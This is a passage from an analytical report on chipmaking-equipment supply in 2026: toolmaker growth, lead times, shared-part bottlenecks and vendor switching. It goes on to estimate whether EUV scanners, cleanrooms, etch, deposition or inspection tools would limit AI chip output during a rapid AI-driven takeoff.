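These rates depend partly on how good the previous year was. ASML's sales for the same quarter were €7.5 billion in both 2024 and 2025, according to ASML (2024) and ASML (2025). Applied's revenue had fallen by 3%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Applied Materials beats forecasts and predicts higher AI chip demand in 2026* (2025). Lam's had already grown by 27% in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Over two years, Lam's revenue therefore roughly doubled, while ASML's and Applied's rose by about half.

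A single quarter can also exaggerate growth. ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion for all of 2026, about 36% more than in 2025. Applied expects its sales of chipmaking systems to grow by more than 40% in calendar 2026, slightly faster than ASML's total sales.

As noted earlier, revenue also reflects prices and the mix of models sold:

revenue growth factor = price factor × mix factor × volume factor

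If a company's revenue grows by 54% while its prices rise by 5% and a shift to more expensive models adds another 10% to the average price, it has shipped only 33% more machines, because 1.54 ÷ (1.05 × 1.10) = 1.33.

Prices rose in 2026, but that probably explains only a small part of the growth. Applied Materials said in its *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that it was charging more for both new and existing products. Its adjusted gross margin rose from 48.1% to 50.6% in a year, according to 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026). If its costs had stayed the same, a price rise of about 5% would have produced that improvement. Its costs also rose, so the actual price rise may have been larger.

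Lam's total also includes a lot of revenue from supporting machines it has already sold. In the June quarter, its overall revenue rose by 30%, according to Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of Lam's earnings call. Revenue from its support business (including spare parts, services and upgrades) rose by 43% to nearly $2.5 billion. That leaves growth of about 23% for everything else, mainly new machines. Upgrades can still add capacity by helping a fab get more wafers from its existing tools.

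ASML's unit sales are a more direct measure of expansion. In the September quarter the company sold 113 new scanners and eight used ones, 48% more than its quarterly average in 2025. This count treats a cheap older scanner the same as an EUV machine, but it suggests that ASML's growth came mostly from selling more machines.

Comparing sales has another problem, because fabs buy different tools in rough proportion to one another. A chipmaker that can get only 30% more scanners has little reason to buy 60% more etchers for the same process, so toolmakers' growth rates will tend to converge, even if some companies could have expanded much faster.

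Some of the 2026 growth in etch and deposition probably came from fabs adding tools to match scanners they had already bought. In November 2025, Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) described that year's leading-edge logic spending as weighted towards lithography, and the company expected demand for process equipment to follow in 2026.

Plans for the next two years differ more. Applied is hiring and training staff to be able to double its quarterly output of systems from its mid-2026 level by 2028. Doubling over two years would mean growth of about 41% a year, compared with 30% for ASML's EUV scanners. Applied has a head start because it has already nearly doubled its manufacturing space over several years. But it has promised only to have the capacity and might not use it all.

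Tokyo Electron plans to triple its capacity in Miyagi by 2027. Lam hasn't published a comparable target, but its workforce grew by about 1,800 people, or 9%, in the June quarter, mostly in its factories and in the teams that install and service tools.

Competition gives toolmakers with rivals an extra reason to expand. An etch company that builds too few machines could lose orders permanently to a rival, while ASML's EUV customers have to wait. But ASML also has a reason to expand, since Fouquet has called avoiding a shortage essential to its position, and any toolmaker that expands too much will have idle factories when the boom ends. Competition probably makes toolmakers somewhat more willing to expand, but the 2026 figures don't show a large effect.

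### Waiting times

Lead times help show whether supply kept up with demand. TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) collected figures from Chinese and Korean trade publications in August. A month later, Wang's *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (2026) reported even longer delays for some parts.

| Item | Lead time in mid- to late 2026 | Source |
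|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | More than a year | TNW |
| Conventional etch and thin-film tools | 12 months, double the earlier figure | TrendForce |
| AMEC's etchers | About 9 months | TrendForce |
| Piotech's deposition tools | About 10 months | TrendForce |
| KLA's tools | About a year on average, up to two years for some | KLA |
| High-end packaging and test equipment | More than 18 months | TrendForce |
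| Imported radio-frequency power supplies | Up to 24 months | TrendForce |
| Some critical parts | Up to 40 months | Wang |

Process tools were somewhat easier to get than EUV scanners. EUV capacity was almost fully booked through 2027, so a chipmaker that ordered a scanner in August 2026 might have to wait at least 17 months, until 2028. An etcher ordered at the same time would typically arrive in 12 months.

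A doubled lead time means that orders grew faster than output:

lead time = machines on order ÷ machines delivered per month

For example, a company that delivers 100 machines a month and has 600 on order has a lead time of six months. If it raises output to 150 a month and the lead time still doubles to 12 months, it has 1,800 machines on order, three times as many as before. Some of those orders may not reflect real need, because customers who fear a shortage order earlier and sometimes order more than they expect to use.

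These figures also depend on whether the wait is measured from the formal order or from an earlier reservation. The three to four months that Tokyo Electron reported and the 12 months for etch and thin-film tools could both be right, because large customers may reserve production months before they place a formal order. For example, Applied's largest customers now give it forecasts for the next eight quarters. A smaller chipmaker without such an arrangement would probably wait longer.

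The Chinese vendors' shorter lead times could mean that they have more spare capacity, or just that fewer chipmakers outside China want their tools. Either way, their lead times are only two or three months shorter.

### When every vendor needs the same part

Adding vendors doesn't automatically make a category of equipment grow faster. The category's growth is the average of its vendors' growth rates, weighted by market share. Suppose three companies sell one kind of etcher:

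| Vendor | Market share | Possible growth | Contribution to the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 20 percentage points |
| B | 35% | 40% | 14 percentage points |
| C | 25% | 30% | 7.5 percentage points |
| Total | 100% | | 41.5% |

A single company that could expand by 41.5% would supply just as many extra machines. Having three vendors does limit the damage from accidents. If a fire stopped A's production for six months, the category would lose 20% of a normal year's output, compared with 50% if the fire hit a sole supplier.

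Now suppose every etcher needs a power supply from the same manufacturer, which can increase its output by only 25%. If nobody has spare power supplies in stock, total etcher output can also grow by only 25%. Vendor A might expand by 50% by buying most of the extra power supplies, but B and C could then grow by only about 8% combined. The industry would have no more etchers than if the vendors had shared the parts equally.

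Chipmakers approve tools for individual steps, which also limits growth. If a chipmaker has approved only C's tool for one step, capacity for that step can grow by 30% at most, unless C prioritises that tool over its other products. Every wafer has to go through that step, so the chipmaker can't raise its output by 41.5% even if A and B have etchers to spare.

Both limits exist in practice. Applied and Lam buy from some of the same makers of power supplies and gas systems. A 24-month wait for a power supply is twice the wait for a whole etcher. The 24-month figure covers imported power supplies and comes from a Chinese publication, so it may partly reflect delays from export controls. Wang's 40 months is a maximum for specialised components, so one ordered in September 2026 could arrive as late as January 2030.

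But most parts can't have been that scarce, or Lam and Applied couldn't have increased their revenue by more than 50%. They had probably ordered the scarcest parts early or found other suppliers. Existing inventory would have helped only briefly. In the June quarter, Lam was turning over its inventory at a rate of three times a year, so it held roughly four months' worth of parts and unfinished machines.

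Lam's chief executive, Timothy Archer, told investors that the company can meet urgent orders because its factories and supply chains in the United States, Asia and Europe aren't all connected to the same demand. That spread should help with metal frames and other parts that many local firms can make, but less with power supplies and valves, which every region buys from the same few specialists. Lam still called lead times "challenging" and was rushing many parts through its supply chain.

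### How much extra equipment could fabs take?

At the start of 2026, a shortage of cleanroom space was limiting equipment sales. Lam expected the shortage to last until new fabs opened in 2027 and 2028, according to Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A toolmaker can't deliver an etcher if the customer has nowhere to put it, so sales from early 2026 are weak evidence of how fast toolmakers could have expanded.

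Lam's forecasts show that fabs found room for more tools than the company expected. It raised its forecast of the industry's 2026 spending on wafer fab equipment from about $135 billion in January to $140 billion, and then to a little over $150 billion in July. Archer explained that customers had squeezed in extra machines and fixed bottlenecks in existing lines. Fixing one bottleneck sometimes made it worthwhile to buy more tools for the next.

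Toolmakers delivered much of this extra equipment at short notice, which is the best evidence that having several vendors added capacity in 2026. But ASML was just as flexible. In July it raised the midpoint of its 2026 sales forecast by 16%, from €38 billion to €44 billion. Lam's forecast for the market had risen by about 11% since the start of the year. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because ASML's includes services and upgrades, but there is no sign in them that a sole supplier responded more slowly.

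Toolmakers can also save space. Applied's new machine for growing crystal layers in DRAM, a type of memory chip, takes up 20% less cleanroom space than its earlier products. A fab can therefore fit five of the new machines where it used to fit four, and if each processes as many wafers per hour as before, it can process 25% more wafers in the same area.

New buildings will soon relieve the shortage of floor space. Lam expects its larger customers to open eight to ten fabs between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, and Applied's customers announced more than ten new projects in a single quarter. Toolmakers will have to equip these fabs while still supplying existing ones. Tool supply, rather than floor space, could then limit equipment sales, which fits ASML's warning about 2027 and 2028. In September, Lam's chief financial officer already described chip demand as sold out and capacity as the constraint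 (Holloway, 2026, *Lam Research says chip demand 'fundamentally sold out'*).

Staffing also limits how fast vendors can expand, because new machines need engineers to install and maintain them. Applied added more than 1,000 customer support engineers in one quarter. Inexperienced staff may take longer to get a tool working, so a machine that ships on time can still start production late.

Chipmakers' caution has also held back orders. Van Gerven notes that earlier booms and busts have made chipmakers wary of building too much, and that large technology companies want them to move faster. Elon Musk has started Terafab, a chip factory project in Texas, partly because existing chipmakers were expanding too slowly for him. ASML says its plans already allow for Terafab's orders.

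### Did chipmakers switch vendors?

No chipmaker has publicly said that it changed etch or deposition suppliers in 2026 to get tools sooner. Chipmakers have reportedly responded to the shortage mostly by securing a place in existing vendors' queues. TrendForce reports that Samsung and SK Hynix were considering ordering earlier. Applied's customers were making longer commitments, and Lam received more down payments.

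This is unsurprising because approving a new tool takes time. Suppose a chipmaker would wait 12 months for its usual etcher and nine months for one from AMEC, which it hasn't approved. If approval takes another 12 months, the AMEC tool will be ready for production after 21 months, nine months later than the usual one. Switching would also risk a lower yield.

Switching makes more sense when a chipmaker has already approved two vendors for the same step, because it can give more of its next order to whichever delivers first. Such shifts may well have happened in 2026 without becoming public, since chipmakers rarely publish how they divide their orders. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence against them, but stronger evidence against a mass move to new suppliers.

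Toolmakers' different growth rates don't show whether customers switched to vendors that could deliver faster. Lam's revenue from machines for making flash memory more than doubled between the March and June quarters because chipmakers were upgrading to devices with more layers. This raised Lam's growth whether or not any customer left a rival. Lam also reported winning some of the most difficult gate-etching steps in DRAM, but it credited its machines' performance and didn't mention faster delivery.

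Chipmakers are most likely to switch vendors in China, where they have already approved many domestic tools. TrendForce says shorter lead times give AMEC and Piotech an opportunity to win orders. Lam's sales in China fell from about $2.0 billion in the March quarter to $1.7 billion in the June quarter. Chinese-owned chipmakers bought less from Lam, while foreign companies with fabs in China bought more.

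Some of those Chinese chipmakers may have chosen domestic tools instead, but Lam said its sales in China normally vary from quarter to quarter. Applied expected its revenue in China to rise in 2026, led by 28-nanometre logic, where Chinese tools are among the strongest alternatives. China's 50% rule also pushes fabs towards domestic tools, so even if they did shift away from Lam, faster delivery might not be the reason.

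## Which equipment would limit chip output in an AI-driven takeoff?

EUV scanners would probably limit the output of advanced chips from about 2028 if demand from AI keeps growing as fast as it has. Until then, cleanroom space, memory and chip packaging are tighter limits. Chipmakers could make up for a shortage of scanners with extra etch and deposition tools, but they would get fewer good chips from each wafer and might run short of those tools instead.

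### What writers on takeoff say about chip equipment

A takeoff is a period when AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, making progress far faster than when people did it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could drive one. In the software loop, AI improves its own algorithms and training. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research needed to design better chips and better ways to make them, including the research ASML does. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and more chips.

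The loops run at different speeds. Training a new model takes about three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but printing as many chips as already exist takes roughly a year, and a new fab takes several years. Better scanners are among the slower parts of the chip technology loop because ASML has to build them and chipmakers have to install them. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten these delays but don't estimate the reduction for any particular tool. They also give the software loop about a 50% chance of speeding up progress by itself, in which case a takeoff could begin without extra chips.

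The chip production loop depends most on equipment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of purchases among 402 industries to estimate how fast the loop could run. By this calculation, a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, after a several-year transition in which machine tools are scarce.

Long lead times don't rule out growth that fast, but suppliers have to expand early. Suppose a scanner takes 18 months from the first part to a working machine. If deliveries double every year, ASML and its suppliers have to start 2.8 scanners today for each one they deliver (2^1.5 = 2.8), compared with 1.5 if deliveries grow by 30% a year.

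But Binder's tables are a poor guide to scanners. A reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion*, a longer version of the calculation, suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. The reply was that chips make up a small share of the economy's physical capital, although a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. The tables probably do hide one, since they describe American production in 2017, when ASML shipped ten EUV scanners, and ASML assembles them in the Netherlands. Even a machine that makes up a tiny share of all capital can limit the output of everything that depends on it.

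An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States is much more sceptical. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* assumes AI can do all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that advanced chip capacity would then grow 17–18% a year, instead of 14%, over the next two or three years. After three years, it would be 59–65% higher than today, instead of 48% higher.

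The engineer calls this estimate a guess, and the 14% baseline already looks low. According to Patel, the world had 250–300 EUV scanners at the start of 2026. Starting from 275, ASML's planned output for 2026 to 2028 would increase the stock by about 25% a year. The engineer's argument about ASML is stronger. The engineer would change their mind if ASML went from making 65 scanners a year to more than 200 within two years, but at 30% annual growth that would take more than four years.

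Research on the limits to AI growth has so far pointed to other parts of the supply chain. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024 by the research group Epoch AI, forecast that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (stacked DRAM chips that sit beside the processor) would limit AI chip production before wafers did. The 2025 figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* support that forecast. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, which left plenty of scanner capacity that could be shifted from phone and computer chips to AI chips.

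### The scarcest tool sets the total

If every wafer needs every type of tool, and no tool can do another's job, the output of a fab is:

wafers per month = the smallest of N₁ ÷ n₁, N₂ ÷ n₂, N₃ ÷ n₃ and so on

N is the number of installed tools of one type, and n is the number of those tools the fab needs for each wafer it produces per month. The table uses Castellano's tool counts to apply this fixed-proportions rule to an imaginary fab that makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV.

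| Tool | Needed for 50,000 wafers a month | Installed | Wafers a month it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV scanner | 20 | 22 | 55,000 |
| Etcher | 350 | 385 | 55,000 |
| CVD tool | 175 | 140 | 40,000 |

This fab makes 40,000 wafers a month. Adding 35 CVD tools would raise its output by a quarter, but adding ten scanners would not raise it at all. Floor space can limit output in the same way, since a fab needs a certain area of cleanroom for each wafer. Course material from Stanford applies the same reasoning to whole data centres, where memory, electricity or networking can be the limiting factor.

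### How many scanners does a gigawatt of AI chips need?

Patel's estimate from March 2026 starts with the Nvidia Rubin chips for a one-gigawatt data centre. Making them takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. EUV scanners print 20 of the roughly 70 patterned layers on each 3-nanometre wafer, which adds up to 1.1 million EUV exposures. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at 2 million, which implies that each DRAM wafer needs nearly five exposures and that memory takes about 40% of the scanners' time.

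Patel assumes that a scanner processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

exposures per scanner per year = 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 591,300

scanners per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 591,300 = 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 and expects ASML to increase its output from 70 scanners in 2026 to 100 in 2030. The world would then have about 700 scanners, enough for roughly 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

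Two corrections to the number of scanners roughly cancel out. Patel thought ASML could make only a little over 100 a year by 2030 even if it expanded aggressively, but ASML may now reach 110 in 2028. If it stayed at 110 a year, the total in 2030 would be about 755. Scanners that arrive during 2030 can work for only part of that year, though, and counting half of them brings the total back to 700.

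Patel's throughput figure matters more. It is 75 wafers an hour, much lower than the 125 that chipmakers once set as the minimum for EUV to be economical. Older machines are slower, and difficult layers need longer exposures, so 75 may be a fair average today. Upgrades and stronger light sources should raise it. The table shows how many gigawatts of AI chips 700 scanners could support each year.

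| Wafers an hour | 30% of scanner time for AI | 50% for AI | 100% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 GW | 103 GW | 207 GW |
| 100 | 83 GW | 138 GW | 276 GW |
| 125 | 103 GW | 172 GW | 345 GW |
| 150 | 124 GW | 207 GW | 414 GW |

The energy research firm Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of EUV exposures in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030. Its base case is 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, well below the 62 gigawatts that Patel's figures give for the same share. Enverus's figure looks too low, because Patel estimates that America alone is adding about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, although that total includes power for cooling and other equipment.

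Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Patel's figure of 700 scanners to calculate that they could make 780–870 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031. It projects a world total of about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. Reaching that total would take around 40% of all EUV capacity over the period if none of today's chips retire. The forecast shows growth slowing from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of EUV.

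When EUV scanners become the limit depends mostly on how fast AI chip output grows. Suppose AI used 22.5% of EUV exposures in 2025 and total EUV capacity grows by 25% a year. If AI chip output doubles every year, AI's share has to rise to 36% in 2026, 58% in 2027 and 92% in 2028, leaving almost no capacity to take from other products. This fits Patel's view that ASML will become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. If AI chip output grows by only 50% a year, the share reaches 56% in 2030, and scanners may not be the limit this decade.

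High prices won't reduce demand for EUV scanners much. The 3.5 scanners needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its price, the data centre would cost at most 2–3% more, and in practice less, because the scanners keep making chips for years.

A gigawatt is a measure of electricity, though, and better chips can do more computing with it. If AI designs chips that do twice as much work with the same power and the same number of wafers, the same scanners would support twice as much computing. A shortage of scanners would then slow the growth of computing without stopping it.

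### Can chipmakers do without some EUV exposures?

The fixed-proportions rule's assumption that no tool can replace another is only partly true for lithography, because immersion scanners can use multi-patterning to print many of the same layers as EUV scanners.

One immersion exposure can print lines about 76 nanometres apart, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. To get finer lines, the fab deposits thin spacers along the sides of each printed line and then etches the original lines away. Two spacers remain where each line stood, about 38 nanometres apart. Repeating the process halves the spacing again, to 19 nanometres. The fab then needs further exposures and etches to cut the long lines into separate wires. One EUV exposure can print lines around 30 nanometres apart, with fewer restrictions on their shape.

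The 3-nanometre wafers for a gigawatt of chips need 1.1 million EUV exposures. Suppose replacing each one takes three immersion exposures, four extra etches and two extra depositions, and every tool runs 90% of the time.

| Tool | Wafers an hour | Passes per gigawatt | Tools per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner (saved) | 75 | 1.1 million | 1.9 |
| Immersion scanner (added) | 200 | 3.3 million | 2.1 |
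| Etcher (added) | 40 | 4.4 million | 14 |
| Deposition tool (added) | 40 | 2.2 million | 7 |

These step counts and speeds are assumptions, and some 3-nanometre layers would need more steps, but they show how the shortage would move to other tools. To make 50 gigawatts of chips a year in this way, fabs would need about 105 immersion scanners, 700 etchers and 350 deposition tools on top of their normal orders, as well as space for these more than a thousand extra machines.

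Multi-patterning also lowers yield. In the example, each wafer goes through 160 more steps. If each step adds 0.0002 fatal defects per square centimetre, the yield of an eight-square-centimetre AI processor falls by 23%. If each step adds 0.001, it falls by 72%. Small alignment errors between the exposures reduce yield further. Each wafer also takes 40 to 60 days longer to finish, because each of the 40 extra exposures adds one to one and a half days.

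Chipmakers could instead make AI chips on older processes that need little or no EUV. Patel's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does about a third as many calculations per second as the newer B100 when both use the same number format. If that were the only difference, existing 7-nanometre fabs could add 50 or 100 gigawatts of useful chips without new scanners.

Patel has three objections. First, Nvidia designed its newer chips for shorter number formats, so comparing them in the old format understates their advantage. Second, large models run on many chips at once, and a less dense process puts less computing on each chip, so more data has to move between chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and a tenth of that between racks. Third, a company can reduce this problem by putting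 several chips in one package, but it can do the same with 3-nanometre chips.

According to Patel, Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips at a given response speed on two large Chinese models. This figure supports the case less than it seems to because, as Patel acknowledges, both chips are made on the same process node. The difference comes from chip design, networking and software, and engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts that companies might make such chips if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

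Stacking memory cells vertically could also save EUV exposures. Flash makers already do this, and DRAM makers plan to by the end of the decade or early in the next. Patel expects DRAM makers still to use EUV, but to get far more memory from each exposure. If 3D DRAM cut the EUV exposures needed for memory by three-quarters, a gigawatt would need about 2.4 scanners instead of 3.4. The fabs would need many more etch and deposition tools, and Patel warns that refitting the fabs would be a large job. For 3D NAND, the stacked form of flash, Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, put lithography at only 10–12% of equipment costs and expected it to fall below 10%.

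China must use multi-patterning for advanced chips. Patel guesses that it could make about 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030. On Castellano's ratios, 100 scanners would equip fabs for 250,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, but those fabs would also need 1,750 etchers and 875 CVD tools. If each etcher has four chambers, that is 7,000 chambers, compared with the 8,800 that AMEC had installed in its entire history by June 2026. If China makes enough scanners, a shortage of process tools could then limit its chip output.

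### What would be scarce, and when?

The answer changes with time, because each kind of new supply needs a different number of years to have an effect.

| Time from the start of the surge | New supply that counts | What AI could speed up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two years | Existing makers build more of their own tools | Scheduling, fault diagnosis, staff training | Fab construction, mirror making, wafer cycle time |
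| Two to seven years | Suppliers with approved tools take on more steps and customers | Recipes, tool design, yield analysis | Reliability runs, test wafers, new optics capacity |
| More than seven years | New companies enter | Scanner design, control software, robotic construction | Proving that a new scanner works for years |

**Cleanrooms** are the first limit, as they already were at the start of 2026. Patel expected them to remain the biggest bottleneck through 2027 because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, which take about two years to finish. The research firm Omdia also expects supply bottlenecks to last until at least 2027 (Cyprus Mail, *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*, 2026).

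Builders can work on many fabs at once, so cleanrooms are unlikely to remain the limit for long. *The AI industrial explosion* suggests that robot crews working around the clock could finish an ordinary factory in three to six months, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. A fab is harder to build because, according to Patel, its air system has to replace all the air every three seconds. Concrete also takes about a month to reach full strength, and crews can't install tools until the building is ready.

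AI can somewhat increase output from existing fabs in the meantime. In Liu's *Lam Research CEO*, Timothy Archer of Lam argues that new fabs alone won't solve the bottlenecks and that AI and robotics can raise productivity. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* puts the typical gain in equipment throughput at 3–5%. For a stock of 340 EUV scanners, that would be like having 10 to 17 more. The real gain may be smaller, because fabs already keep their scanners running most of the time.

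A shortage of **shared subsystems** could hold back every toolmaker in the same two years. A fab keeps running its installed etchers when power supplies are scarce, so a parts shortage only limits how many tools it can add. The largest toolmakers' growth in 2026 suggests that scarce parts delay particular machines more than they limit the whole industry. EUV also has its own supply bottlenecks. According to The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor equipment*, the Taiwanese company Gudeng has over 80% of the market for the sealed pods that protect EUV reticles.

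AI can do little to speed up chip output from scanners that haven't been built. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembling a scanner and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine months. The first wafers then take another three or four months. Even if the mirrors were already finished, the first chips would take 10 to 13 months, and making the mirrors adds several more.

**EUV scanners** are most likely to be the limit from about two to seven years into the surge. By then, chipmakers can use the new cleanrooms, and etch and deposition companies can supply tools for more process steps. Approval usually takes one to three years per step, so a supplier that starts early in the surge can add to supply during this period. A fab that is short of these tools can therefore buy them from several suppliers, while every extra EUV scanner still has to come from ASML.

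ASML already uses AI in its engineering and manufacturing (Vels 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*). AI might help it find faults sooner, simplify assembly or raise throughput. The slowest steps are less of a barrier than the Samsung engineer suggests, because a long process delays output but doesn't cap it. Even if a mirror takes nine months to make, Zeiss can double its yearly output by doubling its polishing, coating and measuring equipment. But Zeiss first has to build that equipment and train people to use it. It also has to believe that the demand will last. Patel thinks many suppliers still don't believe this, and that each one plans for less growth than its customers want.

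**Inspection tools** could also be scarce in these years, since the waits for some of KLA's tools were already long in 2026. But the fixed-proportions rule is weaker for inspection, because a fab can check fewer wafers. Suppose a fab normally inspects one batch in ten after a certain step. With 20% fewer tools, it could inspect one in 12.5, and a fault would spoil about 25% more batches before anyone noticed. That loss is tolerable on a mature process but much worse on a new one, where engineers need inspection results to raise the yield at all. A shortage would therefore delay new processes more than it would reduce output from old ones.

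The need for EUV reticle inspection depends largely on the number of chip designs, because a fab uses one set of reticles for many wafers. If AI led companies to design far more chips, Lasertec's inspection machines could become scarce even if the number of wafers stayed the same.

Beyond seven years, new companies could matter. China might have its own EUV scanners in quantity, and someone might develop a different light source, though Patel puts a very low probability on a replacement for EUV that is simple and easy to mass-produce. AI could shorten the design work and write the control software in either case. It could not shorten every test, because a part that has to last two years may have a fault that appears only in the second year. Engineers can raise the temperature or power to make parts wear out sooner, but they still have to check that the parts fail the same way under normal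 conditions.

The length of the takeoff also affects which countries benefit. If it happens within a few years, computing will grow mainly where chipmakers already have EUV scanners. Patel expects the United States and its partners to do better in that case, and China to have a better chance if progress takes until about 2035. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that a takeoff that depended on automated factories would favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.
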